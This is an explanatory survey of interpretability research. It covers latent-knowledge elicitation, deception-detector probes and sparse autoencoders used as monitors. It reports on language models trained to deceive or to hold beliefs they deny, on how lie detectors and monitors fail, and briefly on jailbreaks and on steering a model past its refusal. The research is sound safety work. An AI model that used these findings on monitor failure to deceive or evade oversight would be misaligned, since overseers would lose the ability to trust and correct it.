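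Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, addressed the shortage of good tests. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, so they knew when the output would be wrong. Simple probes could still recover the correct answer, even on problems harder than those used to train the probes. Anomaly detection methods could also flag that a model had stopped tracking the truth, without any labelled examples of this. The results are encouraging, but Mallen and Belrose created the difference between output and knowledge themselves, and a model that learns to mislead in some other way may represent the correct answer differently.

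Wen and colleagues' label-free training method, internal coherence maximisation, does without a probe. It searches for a set of labels for a whole dataset that has a high score on

score = *α* × mutual predictability − number of inconsistencies

To measure mutual predictability, the method hides each label in turn, shows the model the other labelled examples, and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden labels. The inconsistencies are simple ones, such as when two different answers to the same sum are both labelled correct, and *α* sets the balance between mutual predictability and inconsistency. The search typically starts from eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps any change that raises the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the labels.

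| Task | CCS | Internal coherence | Training on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Helpfulness | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (ordinary human labels) |

Wen and colleagues gave CCS an advantage by using its best layer in each case, but their own method retrains the model, which is much more flexible than fitting a linear probe. They also tested guessing an author's gender from blog posts, a task on which models do better than people. Their method reached about 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while human annotators reached 60%. CCS never came this close to the original aim of getting answers that people can't supply.

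The method still depends on which concepts are prominent in the model. In a test designed to make the method fail, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this rule, and the method did no better than guessing. More worryingly, the method could pick out a prominent concept other than truth. Labels that record what a particular group believes would also be predictable from one another, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the labels are true.

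### Where label-free methods stand in 2026

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how serious this is. On two Llama 3.1 models, they compared CCS, PCA, a variant of internal coherence maximisation that needs less compute, and probes trained with labels on an easier task. None of the methods consistently did well.

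For most methods, adding a character's agreement to one of two solutions to a mathematics problem lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 and a change of tense by less than 2. This fits the idea that more prominent distractions do more damage. Another test used prompts about whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct. Every method except one that combined many PCA directions gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

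Unbalanced data caused a different problem. CCS was designed for datasets with equal numbers of true and false answers, but in practice most computer commands or code will be harmless. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that relied on them reached an AUC above 0.75 at telling malicious commands from safe ones. A probe trained on an easier labelled task reached 0.87 with the larger model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. In one case, however, CCS did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right. This surprised Canavan and colleagues, because subtracting the averages should have removed the information about truth when every solution was wrong.

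The methods also assigned about as much confidence to political value judgments as to arithmetic. Combining several methods helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues warned that such failures may stay hidden in practice, because people would use label-free methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

### Where lie detectors stand in 2026

Supervised probes for truth and deception score much higher, at least on familiar kinds of lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who trained probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions and tested them on new cases of strategic deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports 0.999 for a one-billion-parameter model and also examines whether probes still work when the style changes, such as when responses are written in the style of a pirate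 or Shakespeare. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that training on several styles can fix such failures.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a more fundamental failure, in models that have access to a secret bit (a 0 or 1) and answer a user who claims to be an ally or a rival. A probe trained only where the model answers truthfully had an AUC near 0 where it lied, meaning it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. In the truthful cases the secret bit and the model's answer are always the same, so the training data can't distinguish a probe that tracks the bit from one that tracks the answer. ARC's direct translator and human simulator are indistinguishable in training for the same reason. Probes trained on both truthful and deceptive cases reached an AUC of 1.000, so the information was available, but labeling those cases requires someone to know which ones are deceptive.

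Expectations can also cause probes to fail. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) covers five types of truth in a 70-billion-parameter model. Probes trained on any one type worked on the other four but did poorly on flattering lies and when the user expected false statements. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. They tested eight existing probes, and many failed, especially at comparing correct and incorrect answers given under the same character. This setup is a more realistic version of the Alice experiments, and the failures affect probes trained with labels.

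The broadest comparison is *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), which tested four detectors on 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When the models were instructed to lie, all four detectors improved with model capability. Cooney then trained 13 models to hold beliefs that they denied, and verified the beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. On these models, the detectors based on activations or output probabilities all did much worse. Only a detector based on the written reasoning remained strong, with 82% accuracy averaged over honest and dishonest cases, and this was partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. He concluded that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

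### The claim that failed

CCS failed mainly because the tool itself didn't do its job. It was supposed to single out what a model knows, but it found the most prominent property that met its criteria. On tidy datasets that property was often truth, which is why the first results looked good. No earlier tool could do the job either. PCA was nearly as accurate as CCS but just as likely to pick up some other prominent property, and supervised probes need labels that don't exist for the questions ARC cared about. It still isn't clear that anyone has a tool that can do it.

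The progress claim therefore remains largely untested, and there is some reason to doubt it for detecting deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people without stating anything false. Even a perfect probe for false statements would not detect this kind of deception.

In a talk on the work of Farquhar and colleagues, one of the researchers asked whether interpretability could help, by looking for differences between how a model represents truth and how it represents other consistent features. That would require a way to pick out individual features inside a model, which the developers of sparse autoencoders were trying to provide.

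## Superposition and the arrival of sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2024

Individual features are hard to pick out inside a language model if the model packs more of them into a layer than the layer has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small artificial networks do this and argued that language models probably do too. They used "feature" to mean, roughly, a property of the input that some part of a network responds to, such as text being in Arabic. They found the word hard to define more exactly and offered three working definitions without committing to any.

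### Three concepts in two dimensions

As an invented example, suppose a layer has only two neurons, so its activation is a pair of numbers, and the network has to represent three concepts: cats, law and football. It can give each concept a direction and keep the three as far apart as possible, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

cats = (1, 0)

law = (−0.5, 0.87)

football = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a text involves several concepts, the network adds their directions together. A later layer recovers a concept by computing a score along that concept's direction, as a linear probe does, and replacing any negative score with 0.

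| Concepts in the text | Activation | Scores (cats, law, football) | With negatives set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Law | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Cats and law | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a concept exactly when it occurs alone. When two occur together, the network recovers each at half strength, and when three do, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts containing any of them contain more than one, but if each appears independently in half of all texts, half of all texts contain at least two.

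Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence on rarity when they trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When each was active only 5% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The step that removes negative scores is essential, because a linear network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. Language has many rare topics, which makes superposition plausible in language models, but Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear which results would carry over to real networks.

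If superposition occurs, reading a network neuron by neuron will not work. In the example, the first neuron has the value −0.5 for a text about law and for one about football. Finding and removing one direction at a time doesn't work either. Removing the "cats" direction would set the first neuron's value to 0, leaving law at (0, 0.87) and football at (0, −0.87), which look like the two ends of a single concept.

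### What a complete list of features was for

Elhage and colleagues used "solution to superposition" for any method that would let researchers list all of a model's features. Like Olah later, they hoped to support claims that, for example, a model will never deceive people. Tests alone can't establish such claims because they cover only some inputs. But if everything the network computes is built from a finite list of features, researchers could examine the list instead, and might also find dangers nobody had thought to test for.

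A model needs some representation of deception to follow the plot of a crime novel, so checking that the list of features has no entry for deception would not be enough. The hope was to support a subtler claim, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out a computation.

Olah described further benefits in May 2023. One was finding larger-scale structure, which he expected superposition to obscure in language models. In image models, many features form families whose members differ only in something like orientation or colour, and a person can understand the family without studying every member. He compared the existing work to studying tiny veins, and hoped researchers would eventually find the equivalent of a heart or a respiratory system. Another benefit would come if different models turned out to have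 the same features, because what researchers learned about one model would then help with the next.

These hopes are the progress claimed for this direction, but Olah did not present them as a forecast. He called the proposed way to make claims about all of a model's behaviour a "vague, highly speculative idea" and said there was a significant chance it would not work.

### Why researchers turned to dictionaries

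Researchers seemed to have two main ways to solve superposition. They could train models that don't have it, or they could take an ordinary model and work out its feature directions afterwards. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the first approach had failed. They had even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but single neurons still responded to unrelated things.

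They explained this with a small calculation. Suppose there are four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, a different next word is correct in each, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. The loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct word.

- If the neuron responds only to A, the model is always right about A and otherwise has to guess among three words. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
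- If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words. Its average loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The neuron with two meanings gives better predictions, so training favours it.

That left the second approach, dictionary learning, which looks for a set, or "dictionary", of directions. After having trouble with standard methods, Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which they described as a weak dictionary learning method, partly because it can learn from billions of activations. They also worried that a more powerful method might extract features that the model cannot read. An SAE resembles one of the model's own layers, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping features.

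### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers, an encoder and a decoder. It processes an activation *x* as follows:

1. The encoder gives every dictionary entry a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in *x* plus a constant. Negative scores become 0. This operation is called ReLU.
2. The resulting list of scores, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, is the code. In a trained SAE nearly all of these numbers are 0, so the code is sparse.
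3. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, by its number in the code and adds up the results. It also adds a fixed vector *b*, which is the same for every input:

rebuilt *x* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder's weights and the dictionary directions together to make this loss small:

loss = (squared distance between *x* and rebuilt *x*) + *λ* × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

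The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, whose weight, *λ*, researchers choose. Every direction has length 1, at least in the version that Huben and colleagues used. Without a rule like this, training could shrink the penalty by making the directions very long and the numbers in the code very small.

Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions from the earlier example, and a text strongly about cats gives the activation *x* = (2, 0). Let *b* = 0 and *λ* = 0.4, and let the encoder use the same three directions as its weights, with a constant of −0.2. The scores are 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 for cats and −1 − 0.2 = −1.2 for each of the others, so the code is (1.8, 0, 0). The table compares this code with others for the same activation.

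| Code (cats, law, football) | Rebuilt activation | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (3, 1, 1) | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (1.8, 0, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Both (3, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0) rebuild the activation perfectly. With more dictionary entries than dimensions, there are always many such codes, and the reconstruction error alone can't be used to identify the correct one. The penalty favours the code that uses only "cats". It also causes what researchers call shrinkage. In the last row, a code that understates the strength of "cats" has a slightly lower loss than the correct code.

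In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoided shrinkage with a variant called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to 0, with no penalty. With *k* = 1 and no constant, the code in the example is exactly (2, 0, 0). TopK also lets researchers choose the number of active entries directly, and it rebuilt activations more accurately than the ReLU version at the same sparsity. JumpReLU, a variant from Google DeepMind, gives each entry its own learned threshold. It leaves scores above the threshold unchanged and sets the others to 0, so the number of active entries can vary between inputs.

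Neither term of the loss refers to meaning, just as the loss of contrast-consistent search did not refer to truth. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an SAE with unlimited entries could give every possible activation its own entry. It would rebuild every activation perfectly with one active entry at a time, but would reveal nothing about the model's structure. Real SAEs are far from this extreme, but Bricken and colleagues looked for a better measure of quality than the loss and did not find a satisfactory one.

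### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

The first results came in autumn 2023. Huben and colleagues trained SAEs on two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. To judge an entry, they had a language model read texts that activated it, write a description, and use the description to predict how strongly other texts would activate it. The entry's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In the early layers, SAE entries scored well above neurons and the directions found by other standard methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. Scores also varied widely between entries. Among the first five in one dictionary, the entry for the letter "W" scored 0.55, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

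Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer model and used them to train dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries. On the basis of this work, Anthropic said the next main obstacle was engineering, which meant doing the same for models people use.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did the same for GPT-4 a month later. Both groups found that some dictionary entries stopped responding to anything during training, and they counted an entry as dead if it was never active over 10 million tokens.

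| Model | Dictionary entries | Dead entries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | about 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | 35% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% |

The largest Claude dictionary therefore had about 12 million working entries. Gao and colleagues kept more of their entries working by initializing each entry's encoder weights to equal its direction and adding a loss term that trained dead entries to account for the remaining error.

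Some of the Claude entries were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the SAE only on text. Others responded to security flaws in computer code, to flattery, or to deception. The researchers could also change Claude's behavior through these entries. When they forced an entry for scam emails to ten times its usual maximum, Claude wrote a scam email it would otherwise have refused to write. They warned against reading much into the existence of a deception entry, since a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone.

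How much of each model the dictionaries captured is harder to measure. On average, fewer than 300 entries in the Claude dictionaries were active for any given token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real activations in one layer with the rebuilt ones. By a common measure, this preserved 98.2% of the model's performance, but the measure's baseline is setting the whole layer to zero, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 did with the rebuilt activations. They found it was 10% of what GPT-4 itself had needed.

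### How many features were missing

The plan required a complete list of features, but the list for Claude 3 Sonnet had obvious gaps. The model could name every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own entry depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. As a rough rule, a dictionary with *N* working entries had an even chance of including a concept that appeared once in every *N* tokens. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, an even chance would require about a billion working entries.

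A missing entry doesn't always mean that the information is lost. Entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, even if the city has no entry of its own. But Templeton and colleagues thought they probably still had too few entries by orders of magnitude. Finding all the features in all the layers with existing methods would have taken much more computing power than training Claude did.

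Olah returned to this in July 2024 in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal research notes. He wrote that the largest dictionary had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features. He compared the missing features to dark matter. Better SAEs would reveal more of them, as better telescopes reveal fainter objects, but most of a network's features might be too rare to find unless someone invented a much more efficient method, which he did not rule out.

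Olah noted that rare features matter less because they come up less often. That is reasonable for understanding most of what a model does, but less reassuring for claiming that a model will never do something, because the exception may occur in a rare situation that involves rare features.

### A new list of obstacles

The same collection included a note called "The Next Five Hurdles". Olah recalled that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem, followed by scalability. There had since been "very significant progress" on superposition, and he now saw five further hurdles. Templeton and colleagues had described obstacles of the same kinds two months before:

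- SAEs find only some of the features.
- A model may spread one feature over several layers, while an SAE reads only one layer.
- Attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, may have their own form of superposition.
- When features overlap, the model's weights appear to connect features that have nothing to do with each other. These "interference weights" make it hard to see which connections matter.
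- Even with a full list, there would be too many features and circuits for people to study one by one.

The fourth of these questions is whether researchers can safely ignore interference weights. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, suggested that the answer might determine whether anyone can analyse a whole network.

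Olah had named scalability as a separate condition from the start, and by his own account he would also have mentioned attention superposition, though as a minor problem. It would therefore be unfair to say that he simply changed his criteria later. Anthropic's claim that engineering was the next main obstacle held up less well. Less than eight months later, Templeton and colleagues wrote that some limitations of their work were "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research to address".

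Olah was still optimistic in July. He argued that superposition had made it hard even to start on later problems, while researchers could work on the new problems in parallel. If he was right, progress on any of them would help, and researchers did not have to solve one before starting on the others.

### Whether a complete list exists

All of this assumes that a complete list of features exists. For the list to describe everything a model does, each thing the model represents must have its own direction, and each direction must have a meaning that people can understand in isolation. Critics call this the strong feature hypothesis. It goes far beyond the well-supported claim that many concepts correspond to directions.

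One reason for doubt is that models may build concepts out of parts. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. Six entries describe it fully, but a larger dictionary could have nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". The sparsity penalty favours the longer list. If "red" and "circle" are perpendicular directions and each has strength 1, using both entries adds 2 to the sum of the code, while a single "red circle" entry adds only √2 ≈ 1.41. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the choice is between 200 entries and 10,000. The longer list hides the simple rule that the model uses, even though it looks more complete. Templeton and colleagues found a single San Francisco entry in their smallest dictionary and eleven more specific ones in the largest. It is difficult to tell from the number of entries whether such growth reveals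 new features or splits old ones.

Some parts of a computation may also have no meaning outside it. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Someone who looked only at the texts that activated a feature like this would probably find no pattern. Elhage and colleagues had a partial answer, because they always intended to study how features work together in circuits as well as what activates them.

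The most serious doubt is that a system can behave as if it had a goal or a rule without representing it anywhere. A chess program may prefer one move to another because a search through thousands of continuations favoured it. The program stores the result, but it may not represent why the move is better. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. If a model's tendency to deceive were tacit, a complete list of its features would not include it, and a safety claim based on the list would be wrong. The argument describes a possibility and doesn't show that language models work this way. Even if the list is incomplete, SAEs can still be used to look for features that represent something dangerous, and those are worth finding.

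In another note from July 2024, Olah replied to part of this. Other researchers had found features that seemed to need more than one dimension. The days of the week are a natural candidate, since "midnight on Tuesday" might lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. Olah acknowledged that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated two claims: that each feature is a single direction, and that features behave linearly. Features behave linearly if the network combines them by adding them and makes one stronger by scaling it up. He thought only the second claim was essential. A feature could then be a circle of directions, and most existing methods would need little change.

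On this view, a complete list might still exist, but some of its items would be continuous families of directions. This answers the objection that features are not separate, countable things, but it creates a practical difficulty for SAEs, whose dictionaries consist of single directions. An SAE could divide the circle for the week into 7 entries, one for each day, or 168, one for each hour, and nothing in its loss would identify the entries as parts of one feature. The reply also doesn't help with tacit knowledge, which has no direction or circle of its own. Olah was not confident that any of these definitions would last.

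A monitor for one kind of behaviour needs only a few features that respond reliably to that behaviour, rather than a complete list. Researchers could therefore test SAEs as monitors without first settling how many features a model has.

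## Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can train two types of probe to monitor for one kind of behaviour. An ordinary linear probe, which these studies call a dense probe, uses the whole activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe is a classifier trained only on the few entries in the SAE's code that differ most between positive and negative examples.

The dense probe has more information to work with, so it should win when labelled examples are plentiful and similar to later inputs. Researchers hoped SAE probes would do better under harder conditions. Smith and colleagues distinguished three kinds of pattern a probe can learn. Noise is specific to the training examples and predicts nothing elsewhere. A spurious correlation, such as question marks in the harmless requests, holds throughout one dataset but not in another. The true signal holds in both. With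 enough data, any probe learns to ignore noise, so its performance on new kinds of input depends on whether it learned the signal or the spurious correlations.

A dense probe on Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, has about 3,500 weights and can combine many faint spurious patterns. Smith and colleagues assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that an SAE would represent each with one entry or a small cluster of entries. A probe limited to a few entries would then have to rely on the main concepts, because it would have too few entries to combine the faint patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues expected a similar advantage when labels were scarce or unreliable.

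### A test on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes/no question about a short text. The questions ranged from easy ones, such as whether a named historical figure was male, to ones that are hard even for people, such as whether a headline had run on the front page. The researchers recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text, in the layer where the baselines did best. They used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind had trained and released. They built probes with 16 entries, which are easier to interpret, and with 128, which score higher.

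They began with standard conditions (balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples). When they added SAE probes to the five baseline methods in the "quiver of arrows" test, the simulated practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

An extra option can lower the test score because the practitioner has to choose a probe without seeing the test data. Suppose a dense probe scores 0.90 on the validation set and 0.89 on the test set, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.88. The practitioner picks the SAE probe for its higher validation score, and the test score is 0.01 lower than it would have been with the dense probe.

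The researchers had expected this, because they thought SAE probes would help only when a dense probe struggles. They therefore made the tasks harder in four ways.

| Difficulty | What the researchers varied | Result of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | no average gain |
| Label noise | up to half of the training labels flipped | no average gain |
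| Shifted inputs | test texts in another language, with altered names, or otherwise different (8 tasks) | often worse than logistic regression |

The quiver test works only if the validation data resemble the test data. Label noise and shifted inputs break this condition, so in those cases the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations. They kept the quiver test for scarce data and class imbalance. The practitioner chose SAE probes on as many as 40 datasets in these harder conditions, so a failure to select them does not explain the lack of a gain.

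One of the shifted tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", shows how an SAE probe can fail. A single dictionary entry detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99, so it appeared to match the concept. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the entry did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the probes were failing because some of their entries were irrelevant. They had a language model rank eight entries by relevance to the task, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. On two of the three tasks they tried, this raised the AUC on shifted inputs by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs gave slightly higher probe scores, but the trend was not statistically significant.

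The study by Kantamneni and colleagues is better evidence about whether SAE probes are worth using than about whether SAEs find the right concepts. They acknowledged that even a dictionary of the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over a dense probe. Using one layer for every task may also have favoured the dense probes. If a layer holds only scattered traces of a concept, a dense probe can add them up, while a probe with 16 entries must leave most of them out.

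### How an early success disappeared

The two lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, at first reached the opposite conclusion. After a two-week project on more than 60 datasets, they published a post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. They could win on more than 40% of the datasets when 30% of the training labels were flipped, and on more than 60% with more noise. The post called SAE probes "a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit", but the pair later added a note at the top saying that the probes are not.

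A 27% win rate helps a practitioner only if she can tell in advance which cases call for an SAE probe. Subhash and Josh had noticed that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when training data was scarce. They had also used test scores to pick both their SAE and their best baseline, which a practitioner cannot do. The quiver test measured how much someone would gain from having SAE probes as an extra method, rather than counting wins.

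The strength of the baseline also mattered, most clearly for probes that read a whole text instead of its last token. Researchers at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes of this kind did slightly better on one dataset about the misuse of biology. They trained a classifier on the highest value that each dictionary entry reached anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

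Their dense probes, however, were still reading only the last token. Anthropic had given its own baseline the same treatment as the SAE, taking the highest value of each number in the activation. This looks fair, but a single number in an activation usually has no meaning of its own, so its maximum is not informative. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained an attention-pooled probe, which computes

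score = *a*₁(*x*₁·*v*) + *a*₂(*x*₂·*v*) + …

Here *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the activations at each token, and *x*·*v* is the usual weighted sum along a direction *v*. The shares *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on add up to 1, and a token gets a larger share if its activation lies further along a second direction, *q*. Training finds both directions. In a long email with one threatening sentence, for example, *q* could give that sentence's tokens the largest shares, and *v* could be used to classify it. When this probe was added to the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

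Another positive result may have the same weakness. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites a paper in which SAE classifiers outperformed probes that read only the last token. But Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against attributing the whole disagreement to the baseline, because the two studies would first have to use the same model, data, choice of entries and classifier.

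Subhash and Josh had been most excited about using SAEs to find faults in datasets. One SAE entry seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and its activity often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. For instance, it was active on "Our love their", which CoLA lists as grammatical. In the later paper, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of CoLA's labels. On those sentences, the entry matched the vote more often than the dense probe did.

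Even this advantage is smaller than it looks. Over all the sentences, the entry and the dense probe agreed with the vote about equally often, so the entry must have done worse on the undisputed ones. Checking where the dense probe disagreed with the labels could also reveal mislabelled sentences. Similarly, in a dataset of human and AI-written text, an SAE entry for punctuation revealed that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. Kantamneni and colleagues later ran a dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it, too, was most active on punctuation. The SAE still had a practical advantage because public tools for describing its entries already existed.

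### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a close study of one safety task, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had tried many tasks. Using the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, Smith and colleagues tested probes that had to recognise requests for harmful help, whether or not the model refused them.

For training, they took harmful requests from a public benchmark and harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, and removed differences in formatting. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also made harmless requests that looked harmful, for example by asking only how many words a harmful text contained. The out-of-distribution test used requests from other sources, two jailbreaks that had not appeared in training, and new harmless tasks such as listing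 synonyms. The training set had 4,046 examples and the out-of-distribution test had 3,850.

The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar inputs and about 0.999 on new kinds of input. A probe using the best single SAE entry could not fit the training data. Probes with five or more entries did much better, and those with about 20 were nearly perfect on familiar inputs but still clearly worse than the dense probe on the new kinds. Smith and colleagues had predicted that the dense probe would fit the training data better than the sparse one but generalise worse.

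They suspected that their SAEs were at a disadvantage because DeepMind had trained them on ordinary text rather than on conversations with the model. Further training on chat data closed about half of the gap to the dense probe, and training new SAEs from scratch on chat data did no better.

Another experiment helps locate the problem by comparing two dense probes, which use every entry of the activations. One was trained on the original activations and the other on the SAE's reconstruction of them.

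| SAE | AUC lost on familiar test inputs | AUC lost on new kinds of input |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| After training on chat data | 0.002 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 would lower an AUC of 0.999 to 0.951. The probe would then rank a harmless request above a harmful one in about 49 of every 1,000 pairs, instead of about one. Some of the relevant information was already missing from the reconstruction. The drop cannot come from harmful intent being too complicated for a few concepts to express, because this probe was not limited to a few entries. This is evidence that the tool failed, although a short list of concepts might also have been inadequate.

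Two features of the experiment worked against the SAE. First, the researchers had used it to find and remove spurious patterns such as the question marks, and the dense probe benefited from the cleaner data. They thought they could probably have found these patterns by simpler means, as Kantamneni and colleagues did. Second, the baseline of 0.999 left SAE probes almost no room to do better, though they could still do worse. The 113 tasks are more informative about whether SAE probes can outperform other methods, because many of them were difficult for every method.

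The two studies are not fully independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both studies used the same layer of Gemma-2-9B and SAEs from Gemma Scope, so a flaw in those SAEs could explain both results. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this concern by repeating their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs from another group. The shared researchers were probably not biased against SAEs, since the DeepMind team had built Gemma Scope and invested heavily in the method. Smith and colleagues wrote that their probing results alone would not have made them change direction.

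In both studies, the SAE probes used the same labels as the dense ones, both to choose entries and to set their weights, so the common objection, that probes get labels and SAEs do not, doesn't apply in this form. A better objection is that every task concerned a concept the researchers had already named. Comparing classifiers on such tasks cannot measure how well SAEs reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Smith and colleagues accepted that they were testing something narrower, but reasoned that if SAEs were going to be useful for ambitious purposes later, they should already make something new possible.

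### Removing knowledge from a model

SAEs might also help people change a model. One proposed use was unlearning, making a model unable to use some body of knowledge while leaving the rest intact. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, using two small Gemma models and a standard set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

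A model can answer such questions correctly by luck, so the researchers asked each question 24 times, once for every possible order of the four options. A model that always chose option A would be right 6 times out of 24. The researchers kept only the questions that the model answered correctly every time, which left 172 for one of the models.

The researchers chose entries that were often active on the hazardous material and rarely active on ordinary encyclopedia text. Whenever one of these was active, they replaced its value with a fixed negative number. Setting the value to zero had no useful effect, although it would seem the natural way to remove a concept.

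Farrell and colleagues compared the SAE method with an existing one called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which retrains part of the model to disturb its activations on the unwanted material and preserve them elsewhere. Both methods could lower the score on the biology questions by similar amounts. The SAE method did more damage to answers about unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but less to the model's ability to predict ordinary web text. They concluded that the SAE method's side effects were similar to or larger than those of RMU, and that either the SAEs or the way of using them would need a large change.

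They also tested whether the direction of the push mattered. They used the chosen entries to determine when to intervene, but pushed the activations along the directions of random other entries. On one model this made the unlearning much less effective, as expected if the entries represent the knowledge. On the other model the unlearning worked just as well. On that model, the SAE seems to have served mainly as a detector for biology, and any large disturbance was enough to spoil the answers.

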